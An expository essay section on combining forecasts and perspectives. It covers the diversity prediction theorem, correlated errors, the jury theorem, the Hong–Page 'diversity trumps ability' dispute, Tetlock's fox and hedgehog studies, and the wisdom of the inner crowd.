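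Two years later, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argued that the term “outside view” was doing more harm than good among people who discuss AI. They used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for suspected bias, distrusting anything that sounds weird, and averaging several methods by intuition. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, the method that the research had tested. The other methods might also be good, but they need evidence of their own. Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term and naming the specific method instead. The criticism applies to cluster thinking, which often counts conventional wisdom and expert opinion as separate outside views. Studies of reference classes don't show how much weight either deserves.

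In a critical review posted under *Taboo "Outside View"*, one reader objects that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet both words remain useful, and would ask speakers what they mean instead of banning the phrase. Another reader sees a real distinction between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, but doesn't think either has automatic scientific backing. Kokotajlo called the moderate version sensible but still preferred the stronger one. Whether people keep the phrase makes little difference, since the critics also want them to be more specific when it matters.

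### Overconfidence

The main objection to trusting an inside view is that people who do so are often overconfident. The shoppers who planned in detail were more optimistic than those who didn't, but no more punctual. Hanson expects people to explain why their own case is an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom. Tetlock's 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* describes political advisers on the left and right who rationalized their wrong predictions after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union.

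Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under probability theory, given their earlier statements. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change when events proved them right and 19% when events proved them wrong. Foxes made about 60% in both cases. If events required a drop from 80% confidence in a theory to 50%, a typical hedgehog would drop to about 74% and a typical fox to about 62%. A hedgehog's confidence in a theory can therefore grow over the years even if the theory fails as often as it succeeds.

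These findings are about people, not explicit models with fixed rules. But a model's author can still make excuses for its failures, which is why Bueno de Mesquita urges researchers to publish predictions before they know the outcome. He also reports winning a 2003 US defence agency contest between about six quantitative methods for predicting al-Qaeda's tactics and targets. Hanson replied, in the same exchange with Gardner and Tetlock, that the rivals were probably all hedgehog methods too, so the contest didn't test whether a good causal model beats a varied group of foxes.

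## Why an average can beat its members, and when it does not

The case for combining starts from the premise that a combination beats its typical member. A few lines of algebra prove that this is always true for simple averages scored by squared error. The same algebra shows how an average can still be far worse than its best member. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the result for ensembles of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

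### The ambiguity decomposition

A member's error is the gap between its forecast and the average, plus the gap between the average and the truth:

forecast − truth = (forecast − average) + (average − truth)

Squaring this gives the square of each gap plus twice their product. Over all the members, the products cancel, because the gap between the average and the truth is the same for everyone and the members' gaps from their own average sum to zero. So the members' mean squared error equals their variance around the average plus the squared error of the average. Rearranged, this is the ambiguity decomposition:

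squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − variance of the members

Krogh and Vedelsby call the variance "ambiguity", and Page calls it diversity. Here are two examples in which the truth is 100:

| Forecasts | Average | Members' squared errors | Mean squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 400, 100, 625 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
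| 101, 120, 130 | 117 | 1, 400, 900 | about 434 | about 145 | 289 |

If the true value is 100 and the forecasts are 80, 110 and 125, the errors fall on both sides of the truth, and the average of 105 is closer than any single forecast. If the forecasts are 101, 120 and 130, all three are too high. Their average then has a squared error of 289, which is lower than the members' mean squared error of 434 but higher than the best member's squared error of 1.

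The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Variance can't be negative, so the average's error is never larger than the members' mean error, and the two are equal only if all the members agree. As Krogh and Vedelsby put it, a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

The "typical member" here means one picked at random, which is a low bar. The result also applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error. For example, the scores of the three advisers on the Abbottabad raid average 0.134 on the one-outcome scale, while their average forecast of about 72% scores 0.080. That is better than the typical adviser's score but worse than the scores of the two who said 95% and 80%.

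*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a wise crowd as one whose combined judgment has a lower expected squared error than that of a randomly drawn member. The definition also allows the draw to favour skilled members. A simple average can lose to such a draw, but an average that weights members by their chance of being drawn can't, because the decomposition also holds for weighted averages. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which people made biased predictions about sports results, and finds that the crowd was wise in this sense even though it was not particularly accurate.

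The guarantee also depends on using a mean. Suppose the truth is 100 and the forecasts are 100, 130 and 130. The members' mean squared error is 600. The mean forecast, 120, has a squared error of 400, but the median, 130, has a squared error of 900. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, when this form of it holds only for squared error and a mean. So the guarantee doesn't extend to the medians and caps that suit cluster thinking.

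Disagreement among forecasts therefore sets a minimum for their average error before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasts 80, 110 and 125 have a variance of 350, so their mean squared error must be at least 350, whatever the outcome. Agreement does not show that the error is small, because all the forecasts can be wrong in the same way.

More disagreement does not necessarily make an average better. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls it a basic mistake to conclude from the formula that it does, because the same forecasts determine both the variance and the members' errors. If the forecaster who said 125 says 155 instead, the variance rises from 350 to 950. But the members' mean squared error rises from 375 to 1,175, so the squared error of the average rises from 25 to 225.

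Romaniega accuses Page of making this mistake in a lecture, where Page said that a large collective error requires low diversity. In fact, the collective error is large whenever the members' mean error is much larger than their diversity, even if their diversity is also large. Romaniega also quotes a more careful passage from Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page writes that picking the three people with the most diverse predictions makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

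### Correlated errors

The decomposition describes existing forecasts. Someone deciding how many forecasters to consult needs to know how much each additional one is likely to help, which depends mostly on whether the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* members have no systematic bias, their errors all have the same variance, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one member's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the members always miss by the same amount in the same direction. The variance of the average's error is then

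(variance of one member's error) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would simply be divided by the number of members. So *n* correlated members are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

uncorrelated ones, which is their effective number:

| Error correlation | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
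| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten members are worth 2.7 uncorrelated ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 3.3. The limit is 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, because averaging doesn't remove the error that members share. Going from ten members to a hundred at this correlation raises the effective number by only about 0.6, while ten members with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth 5.3.

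This gives a way to discount a long list of supporting arguments or experts. Ten analysts who read the same reports and trained in the same department may provide only as much information as two independent analysts. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting people see each other's predictions made the predictions more correlated and could make the crowd less accurate.

Negatively correlated errors are even better than independent ones. Averaging two members whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as averaging four whose errors are uncorrelated, because when one of the two is too high, the other is usually too low. Davis-Stober and colleagues compare this to hedging a financial portfolio, and find that the best judge to add to a crowd can be a less skilled one who makes different mistakes. This benefit is limited because the members of a large group can't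 all have strongly negative correlations with each other. If A tends to err in the opposite direction from both B and C, then B and C will tend to err together.

They also find that a weighted average is almost always better than relying on the single best member, unless someone can identify that member with certainty. Equal weights are riskier when skill varies a lot. With two advisers, how large the skill gap must be to justify dropping the weaker one depends on how correlated their errors are.

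### Shared bias

The effective number does not account for systematic bias. Suppose each forecast equals the truth, plus 5, plus an individual error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging ten forecasts reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared error of 5 unchanged.

A single forecaster has an expected squared error of 125, of which 25 comes from the bias and 100 from the scatter. Averaging ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 reduces the total to about 62, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 55. Even if the forecasters' individual errors were uncorrelated, the total could not fall below 25.

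A constant bias is also easy to overlook. The usual correlation coefficient subtracts each member's average error, then measures whether the remaining errors go up and down together. Forecasters who all share an upward bias of 5 can therefore appear independent. Comparing their average forecast with outcomes would reveal the bias, but this requires a record of outcomes on similar questions.

Biases cancel if they point in different directions. If half the forecasters are 5 too high and half are 5 too low, the bias of the average is zero. This is a reason to combine different kinds of models, not just versions of one. In the analysis by Wood and colleagues, models from one family that differ only in training data or other random details have the same bias as their average, so combining them reduces only the scatter.

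### Trading off bias, variance and diversity

Wood and colleagues generalize the ambiguity decomposition by asking what would happen if someone built the same ensemble many times from different samples of data. A member's bias is how far its central prediction, over all these samples, is from the best possible one. Its variance is how much its prediction changes from sample to sample. The expected loss of the ensemble is then

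noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict, and diversity is how far the members' predictions typically are from the combined one. For squared error, the bias term is the squared distance, like the 25 in the example above.

This formula holds for squared error, for cross-entropy (which penalizes a probability forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened), for the Poisson loss used for counts, and for a larger family called Bregman divergences. Each requires its own way of combining forecasts, such as the ordinary mean for squared error and a geometric mean for cross-entropy. With two members, taking the geometric mean involves multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Forecasts of 70% and 97% combine to about 90%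 this way, compared with an ordinary mean of 83.5%. Under cross-entropy, an ordinary mean still never does worse than the typical member, but the size of the gain depends on what happens as well as on how much the members disagree.

The formula does not hold for absolute error, or for scoring answers simply as right or wrong.

Diversity is subtracted in the formula for an ensemble's error, so researchers have often tried to maximize it. Wood and colleagues think this is a mistake, because most changes that increase diversity also change the bias or the variance. Suppose you add independent random noise with a variance of 100 to each of ten members' predictions. Diversity rises by 90, but the average variance rises by 100, so the ensemble's error rises by 10. When the members come from one model family, diversity can't exceed their average variance, so at most it cancels that variance.

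Their experiments with decision trees, which predict by applying a series of tests to the data, show both sides of this trade-off. A single tree with at most eight levels of tests had a mean squared error of 0.47 on California housing data. Averaging 30 such trees, each trained on a resampled version of the data, reduced the error to 0.35. Removing the depth limit reduced it to 0.30, and also randomizing which features each tree could use reduced it to 0.28. The individual trees became less stable at each step, but the increase in diversity outweighed this.

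When Wood and colleagues added more trees of the same kind and changed nothing else, bias and variance stayed the same and diversity accounted for the entire improvement. In their comparison of neural networks, small networks were more diverse, but ensembles of larger ones still did better because each member was better.

In the large tree ensembles, diversity had cancelled nearly all of the variance, and most of the remaining error was bias, which more trees would not have removed. People who already consult many similar perspectives are in much the same position. They would probably gain more from improving those perspectives or finding a different kind than from adding another similar one.

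### Voting

A vote lacks the guarantee that an average has. The main result on voting, the Condorcet jury theorem, assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter is independently right with the same probability. If this probability is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If it is below 50%, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero.

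If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, and about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

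Before trusting a majority, it helps to know whether its members do better than chance on this kind of question. On a trick question, where most people find the wrong answer more appealing, the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group.

Dependence between voters can also help or hurt, depending on where the errors fall. In the following example, three voters answer five questions, and each voter gets three right:

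| | Voters who are right on questions 1 to 5 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Well-placed errors | A and B; A and C; B and C; A and B; C only | 4 of 5 |
| Badly placed errors | all; all; A only; B only; C only | 2 of 5 |

Every voter is right 60% of the time in both cases, but the majority is right 80% of the time in one and 40% in the other. In the bad case, the voters are all right on two questions, which is more correct votes than a majority needs, and they lose the other three questions two to one. Wood and colleagues call this "good" and "bad" diversity, terms that one of them, Gavin Brown, introduced in a 2010 paper with the computer scientist Ludmila Kuncheva. Dissent is good when the majority is right, because the group gets the right answer despite some members' errors, and bad when the majority is wrong, because the group outvotes the members who had the right answer. Wood and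 colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer, however the answers are combined.

Romaniega regards the jury theorem as an insight that people could not reach without the mathematics, and notes that later work extends it to correlated votes. He also says that people often use it to support conclusions that don't follow from it. The theorem is relevant to cluster thinking when each perspective recommends an action instead of giving a number. If five perspectives favour one option and two favour another, the majority is reassuring only to the extent that the perspectives are better than chance and make different mistakes.

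### "Diversity trumps ability"

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make the stronger claim that a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best individual performers. This result is about searching for solutions and involves no averaging. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit in problem solving to how people's tools build on each other.

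In Hong and Page's theorem, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, and all solvers agree on how good each one is. A solver starts from one solution and either keeps it or moves to another that is at least as good. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point, but whenever one is stuck short of the best solution, another can make progress. Solvers take turns until nobody can improve on the current solution.

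Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, from *a* (the worst) to *d* (the best):

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. But a team of copies of solver 1 gets stuck at *b* if it starts from *a* or *b*. If solver 2 joins, it moves the team from *b* to *c*, and solver 1 then moves it to *d*.

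The theorem extends this to random teams by drawing solvers from an unlimited supply of copies. The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and a team with all six always finds the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best solver at least 50 times, so the "best 50" are all copies of that solver. The random team wins because the best solver sometimes gets stuck.

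Thompson argues that the theorem is false as Hong and Page state it, and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can be equally good. If *b* and *c* have the same value, and one solver can only move from *b* to *c* while another can only move from *c* to *b*, they can keep switching without getting any closer to the best solution, *d*. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this. But the corrected theorem then amounts to little more than the claim that a team containing everyone, which is assumed to be able to always succeed, beats copies of one solver who is assumed to sometimes fail. Page had told employers to keep the theorem in mind when picking 200 people from thousands of applicants, but Thompson replies that it would apply only if an employer could clone the applicants.

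According to Romaniega, the economist Daniel Kuehn replied that a rule for breaking ties would repair the theorem. Romaniega answers that such a rule can choose between *b* and *c* but can't get anyone to *d*. Assuming that some solver can always make a strict improvement would repair the theorem, but that is an assumption about ability, since the team needs someone who is better exactly where the others fail. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, consider the error minor and say that Page had already added a sufficient assumption in 2007. They regard Hong and Page's computer simulation as the main evidence and the theorem as a partial explanation of it.

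The simulation places 2,000 solutions in a circle and gives each a random height. A solver has three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 5, and moves forward by one of them whenever that takes it higher. In 1,000 runs by Grim and colleagues, teams of nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best solvers, and did better in 97.6% of runs.

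Thompson reproduced the result too, but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. Teams that maximized Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median random team. However, this measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats solvers with steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they use the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead chose teams that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these did significantly better than random teams, which is good evidence against Thompson's explanation. The benefit of coverage also fits the results for the best performers. On one of Grim and colleagues' landscapes, the nine best solvers used only five of the twelve available step lengths between them, while nine random solvers would use about eleven on average.

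Grim and colleagues object to the popular reading of the result for a different reason. Because the heights are random, a solver who does well on one landscape has no advantage on the next. The "best" solvers are mostly lucky, so beating them doesn't show that a diverse team would beat experts. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, skill began to carry over from one problem to another. Beyond a moderate level of smoothness, the best performers won, but only by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 in one case).

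Random teams regained their advantage when solvers had more step lengths to choose from, or when all members searched at once and the team adopted the best result. Teams that mixed top performers with random members often did better than teams of only one kind. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are inadequate to show when.

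This leaves the modest claim that the best team need not consist of the best individuals, because they may all get stuck in the same places. Which kind of team does better depends on the problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, summarizes earlier research in its introduction as finding that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, while ability matters more for difficult technical problems.

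The claim also depends on the team recognizing an improvement when someone proposes one. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which one member of an otherwise capable and diverse team makes a solution worse from a single starting point. That team can fail if it gives up whenever two members keep undoing each other's changes, and a less diverse team whose members never make a solution worse then does better. Forecasters face a harder version of this problem, because they can't check which of two forecasts is closer to the truth until the outcome is known.

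## Are eclectic thinkers better forecasters?

People usually cite Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) for the claim that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts and comparing them with what happened. He asked 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties, for probabilities. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he got the idea while serving on a committee where renowned experts made confident but contradictory predictions about Soviet intentions, and no counterargument changed their minds.

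A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. An expert who allotted 2, 5 and 3 points was giving probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The main forecasts looked one, three and five years ahead, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). A few smaller exercises asked about 10, 25, 50 and 100 years ahead.

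Published counts of the forecasts differ by a factor of three. Gardner and Tetlock mention some 28,000 predictions, while a review of their later book, *Superforecasting*, counts 82,361. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* calls the larger number "probability estimates", which probably explains the gap. An answer to a three-outcome question contains three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450, or roughly 97 questions per expert. The smaller number better reflects how much evidence there is, because the three probabilities in an answer must add up to 100% and so aren't independent.

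### How Tetlock measured foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock compared many traits with forecasting accuracy, including whether experts were foxes or hedgehogs. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or right made no significant difference. Better-known experts did slightly worse. Style of reasoning had the strongest link with accuracy. When a researcher tests many traits and reports the strongest link, that link tends to look stronger than it is, so it needs to be tested on new forecasters.

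Tetlock placed experts on the scale by whether they agreed with 13 statements. He weighted the statements by factor analysis, a method that looks for answers that tend to go together. *Quiz*, an earlier post on the blog Overcoming Bias, converts the weights into points, with positive scores for foxes. These are eight of the statements, in paraphrase:

| Statement | Points for agreeing |
|---|---|
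| On Berlin's scale, I am towards the fox end | 7 |
| I don't like it when a question has many possible answers | −6 |
| I still want to hear other opinions after making up my mind | 5 |
| In most conflicts, I can see how both sides might be right | 5 |
| Simple explanations of politics are closer than many people think | −5 |
| People more often drop good ideas too soon than keep bad ones too long | −5 |
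| Politics is more like a cloud than a clock | 4 |
| I usually make important decisions fast and with confidence | −4 |

Disagreeing with a statement reverses the points, so scores run from −54 to 54. Most of the statements are about tolerating ambiguity, listening to opponents and being slow to decide. None is about consulting several models and weighing their conclusions. A person with a high score is therefore open-minded, but may not practise anything like cluster thinking.

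### What the 2005 study found

The experts as a group were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a radio show, that when the experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. According to the review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not.

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, Collins reports, so their advantage was not just a matter of giving vaguer answers.

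*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* puts the two groups and several mechanical rules on one scale of accuracy, where the average expert scores zero and higher is better:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Extrapolating each case, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Extrapolating each case, aggressively | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
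| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Matching the recent frequency of each outcome (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The models at the top are statistical formulas that project a variable from its own recent values and those of related variables. They were 0.055 ahead of the foxes, who were 0.04 ahead of the hedgehogs. So a government would have gained less by replacing its hedgehogs with foxes than by then replacing the foxes with a formula. But one mechanical rule, predicting from how often each outcome had recently occurred, did worse than guessing. The best foxes came close to the simple extrapolations, and Gardner and Tetlock say that foxes sometimes beat them.

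The comparison with random guessing makes the experts look worse than they were. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that the questions were hard and the answer options excluded absurd possibilities. Experts therefore got no credit for knowing, for example, that an economy won't grow by a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the general public, did far worse than the experts. Tetlock and colleagues also complain that reviewers exaggerated the experts' failure, and deny that the study found experts no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

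### Expertise, distance and predictions of change

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own field were notably weak. This may be because specialists have more facts with which to defend a favourite theory, and a five-year forecast allows more time for the theory to prove wrong.

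LeCompte also reports that hedgehogs predicted change too often, and to a greater degree than foxes, who were more likely to expect the status quo or a modest change. Foxes may therefore have done better because they expected less to happen, and combining perspectives may have had little to do with it. Somebody who held the single theory that politics rarely changes might have scored well too. The extrapolation rules come close to that theory, and they beat the average fox. But a forecaster who always predicts the status quo can't discriminate well, and foxes discriminated better than hedgehogs. Caution probably explains part of the foxes' advantage, but the published summaries don't separate its effect from that of combining perspectives.

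It is also unclear how far ahead the advantage extends. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's statement in *Superforecasting* that the accuracy of the experts in the 2005 study "declined toward chance five years out". Tetlock and colleagues later scored some of the old forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, on matters that change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the measures of expertise inadequate. They also had no measure of thinking style for these forecasts, so they could not test whether foxes are more accurate than hedgehogs over 25 years.

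### The test in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested the fox hypothesis again, with many more people and much shorter horizons. Mellers and colleagues analysed over 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers on 199 questions from the first two years of the IARPA tournament. The questions stayed open for an average of 109 days. IARPA chose them, so the researchers could not pick questions that favoured their own hypotheses. A typical question was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date.

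The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and knowledge tests before they started. The project then randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probabilistic reasoning. The first year also included groups that were trained in scenarios or worked alone but could see others' forecasts. Because the superforecasters worked in elite teams during the second year, Mellers and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the results.

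Forecasters did better than chance, and the differences in skill between them lasted. On the 0-to-2 scale, their average Brier score was 0.30, well below the 0.53 they would have scored by giving every option equal probability. When Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Kokotajlo cites a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next.

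Thinking style was a much weaker guide. The following table gives the correlation of each trait or condition with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that higher means more accurate:

| Trait or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Reasoning about visual patterns | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (tests in years 1 and 2) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
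| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Being more of a fox than a hedgehog | 0.09 |
| Low need for closure | 0.03 |

Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of judging evidence without favouring one's existing beliefs. Need for closure is the wish to reach a definite answer quickly. Squaring a trait's correlation with accuracy gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with that trait, which is about 1% for open-minded thinking, 5% for pattern reasoning and 24% for updating. The link with open-minded thinking was no longer statistically significant when Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork in a regression, though a weak link remained in a more elaborate model of how the traits relate to each other.

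People who update a forecast can use news that arrived after the question opened. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the benefit of updating disappeared, as they expected, while the other links remained strong.

### A failed replication or a poor measure?

Mellers and colleagues report that the fox-hedgehog measure did not significantly predict accuracy. But its correlation with accuracy, 0.09, was in the direction Tetlock's earlier study would suggest and almost as large as the one for open-minded thinking, which they call significant. With 743 people, a correlation of 0.09 would normally pass the 5% threshold. Perhaps fewer people completed the fox-hedgehog measure, but the article does not explain why the two results differ in significance.

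It is also unclear what the measure was. The article describes a single question in which people rated themselves from 1 (very fox-like) to 5 (very hedgehog-like), but its results table lists scores from 1.9 to 6, which one answer on that scale cannot produce. The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a participant's feedback page, describes a scale with several statements, scored from 1 to 7. Its mean was 3.81 and its standard deviation 0.52, almost the same as the 3.82 and 0.54 in the article, so the published correlation probably comes from this longer scale. If so, the mean of 3.82 puts the volunteers slightly on the fox side, although Mellers and colleagues conclude from it that they saw themselves as slightly hedgehog-like.

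If the measure was a single self-rating question, it was a weak substitute for Tetlock's 13 statements, since the self-rating supplies only 7 of the 54 points on his scale. If it was the longer scale, the null result is harder to dismiss, although the two sample statements on the feedback page are not among Tetlock's 13.

Random error in a questionnaire makes correlations look smaller than they are, and psychologists can estimate by how much. The estimate depends on reliability, which is 1 for a measure without random error. Mellers and colleagues give a reliability of 0.88 for accuracy but none for the fox-hedgehog measure. If that was 0.5, the corrected correlation would be

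0.09 / √(0.5 × 0.88) ≈ 0.14.

The same correction raises the correlation for pattern reasoning from 0.23 to about 0.29. A poor measure could therefore hide some of the foxes' advantage, but only a very poor measure could hide a large advantage.

Other differences between the studies could also have shrunk the effect:

- The volunteers were similar to each other. Their average for open-minded thinking was 5.91 out of 7, and a trait that varies little can't explain much.
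- They saw their scores throughout the tournament, so a hedgehog had repeated reminders that a theory was failing.
- Half or so of them learned fox-like habits in training, such as averaging several estimates and looking at comparable cases.
- The questions usually closed within months, when a big theory has less time to lead anyone astray than it does over five years.

The training is some evidence in favour of those habits, because forecasters were assigned to it at random, so its benefit can't be due to better forecasters choosing to take it. But it taught many things, including how to avoid wishful thinking, so its benefit does not show that averaging helped.

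The tournament results suggest that open-minded people forecast slightly better, but don't confirm that being a fox is the main difference between good and bad forecasters. An adviser's track record, or how often they update their forecasts, is a better guide to choosing one for questions like these than whether they are a fox.

### Bias, information and noise

Correlations can show who forecasts well but not what good forecasters do differently. To investigate this, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divided forecasting errors into three parts in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how closely a forecaster's judgments follow the factors that make events more or less likely. Noise is variation in judgments that is unrelated to the outcome, such as giving 30% on Monday and 50% on Friday based on the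 same evidence.

In their model, every event has a hidden score and happens if the score is above zero. A forecaster sees an imperfect signal of that score and turns it into a probability. If the signal is too high or too low on average, the forecaster is biased. The variation in the signal then has two parts:

variance of the signal = information + noise,

where information is the part that varies together with the hidden score. Two forecasters can have equally variable judgments even though one is responding to relevant news and the other to irrelevant details.

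A Brier score alone doesn't capture this distinction. Noise damages both calibration and discrimination, because it moves forecasts on the wrong questions away from the overall frequency of events.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project and found that lower noise contributed to all the gains from training, teamwork and selecting superforecasters. It accounted for roughly half of the gains overall, while lower bias and better information accounted for about a quarter each. They suggest that superforecasters may owe their success more to disciplined judgment than to an unusual ability to read the news. Nobody can observe noise directly, so the split depends on the model's assumptions, including bell-shaped distributions for the hidden scores and signals. The superforecasters also worked in teams, so their lower noise may not come from individual talent alone.

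This finding gives some support to both sides of the argument about combining perspectives. Averaging removes noise, so a group of ordinary forecasters should be able to recover part of the superforecasters' advantage. Tetlock and colleagues expect a simple average to be enough when people disagree mainly because of noise, and more complex methods to do better when people have different information. But a fixed formula has none of this noise, because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. That may be one reason statistical models did so well in the 2005 study.

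### Can one person imitate a crowd?

If a person's judgments are noisy, asking them the same question twice and averaging the answers should help. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, tested this by asking 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked everyone to guess again, without warning, either in the same session or three weeks later. Compared with the first guess, the average of the two had about 6.5% less squared error when both were made in the same session and about 16% less when they were three weeks apart. A second guess from the same person helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person when made in the same session, and about a third as much after three weeks.

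Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get different guesses from the same person without a wait between them. They asked people to date historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use this new perspective to make a second estimate. Averaging the two answers gave about half the benefit of averaging with another person's answer. People who just guessed again gained almost nothing from averaging. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to cluster thinking, because people had to look for a different approach to the question.

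*Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a less encouraging test. In a reader survey, more than 6,900 people twice guessed the distance between Paris and Moscow, which is 2,486 kilometres. The typical error was 918 kilometres on the first guess and 967 on the second. Averaging each person's two guesses reduced it to 916, while averaging the guesses of two random people reduced it to 714. Removing absurd answers made the benefit of a second guess clearer but still small, with the error falling from 858 to 845 kilometres. One question isn't enough to tell how large the benefit usually is.

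The largest study used competitions at a Dutch casino, where several hundred thousand people guessed how many objects were in a glass container. *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found that averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy, especially when more time passed between them. But even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only about as good as one guess each from two people, according to the Astral Codex Ten post's summary.

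The formula for the effective number of members shows what this ceiling implies. If the errors have no systematic bias and different people's errors are independent, the ceiling of two means that the errors in one person's guesses have a correlation of about 0.5. Two guesses from that person are then worth

2 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.33

independent people. They reduce the expected squared error by 25%, compared with 50% for adding a second person. The remaining guesses can only remove the other half of what one extra person would have removed at once, because about half of the error comes from beliefs that the person brings to every guess.

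These experiments covered facts and quantities rather than political forecasts, but results in the 2005 study are consistent with them. According to Collins, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs. The two averages were about equally accurate. Individual hedgehogs made larger mistakes than foxes, but many of these cancelled out because the hedgehogs believed in different big ideas.

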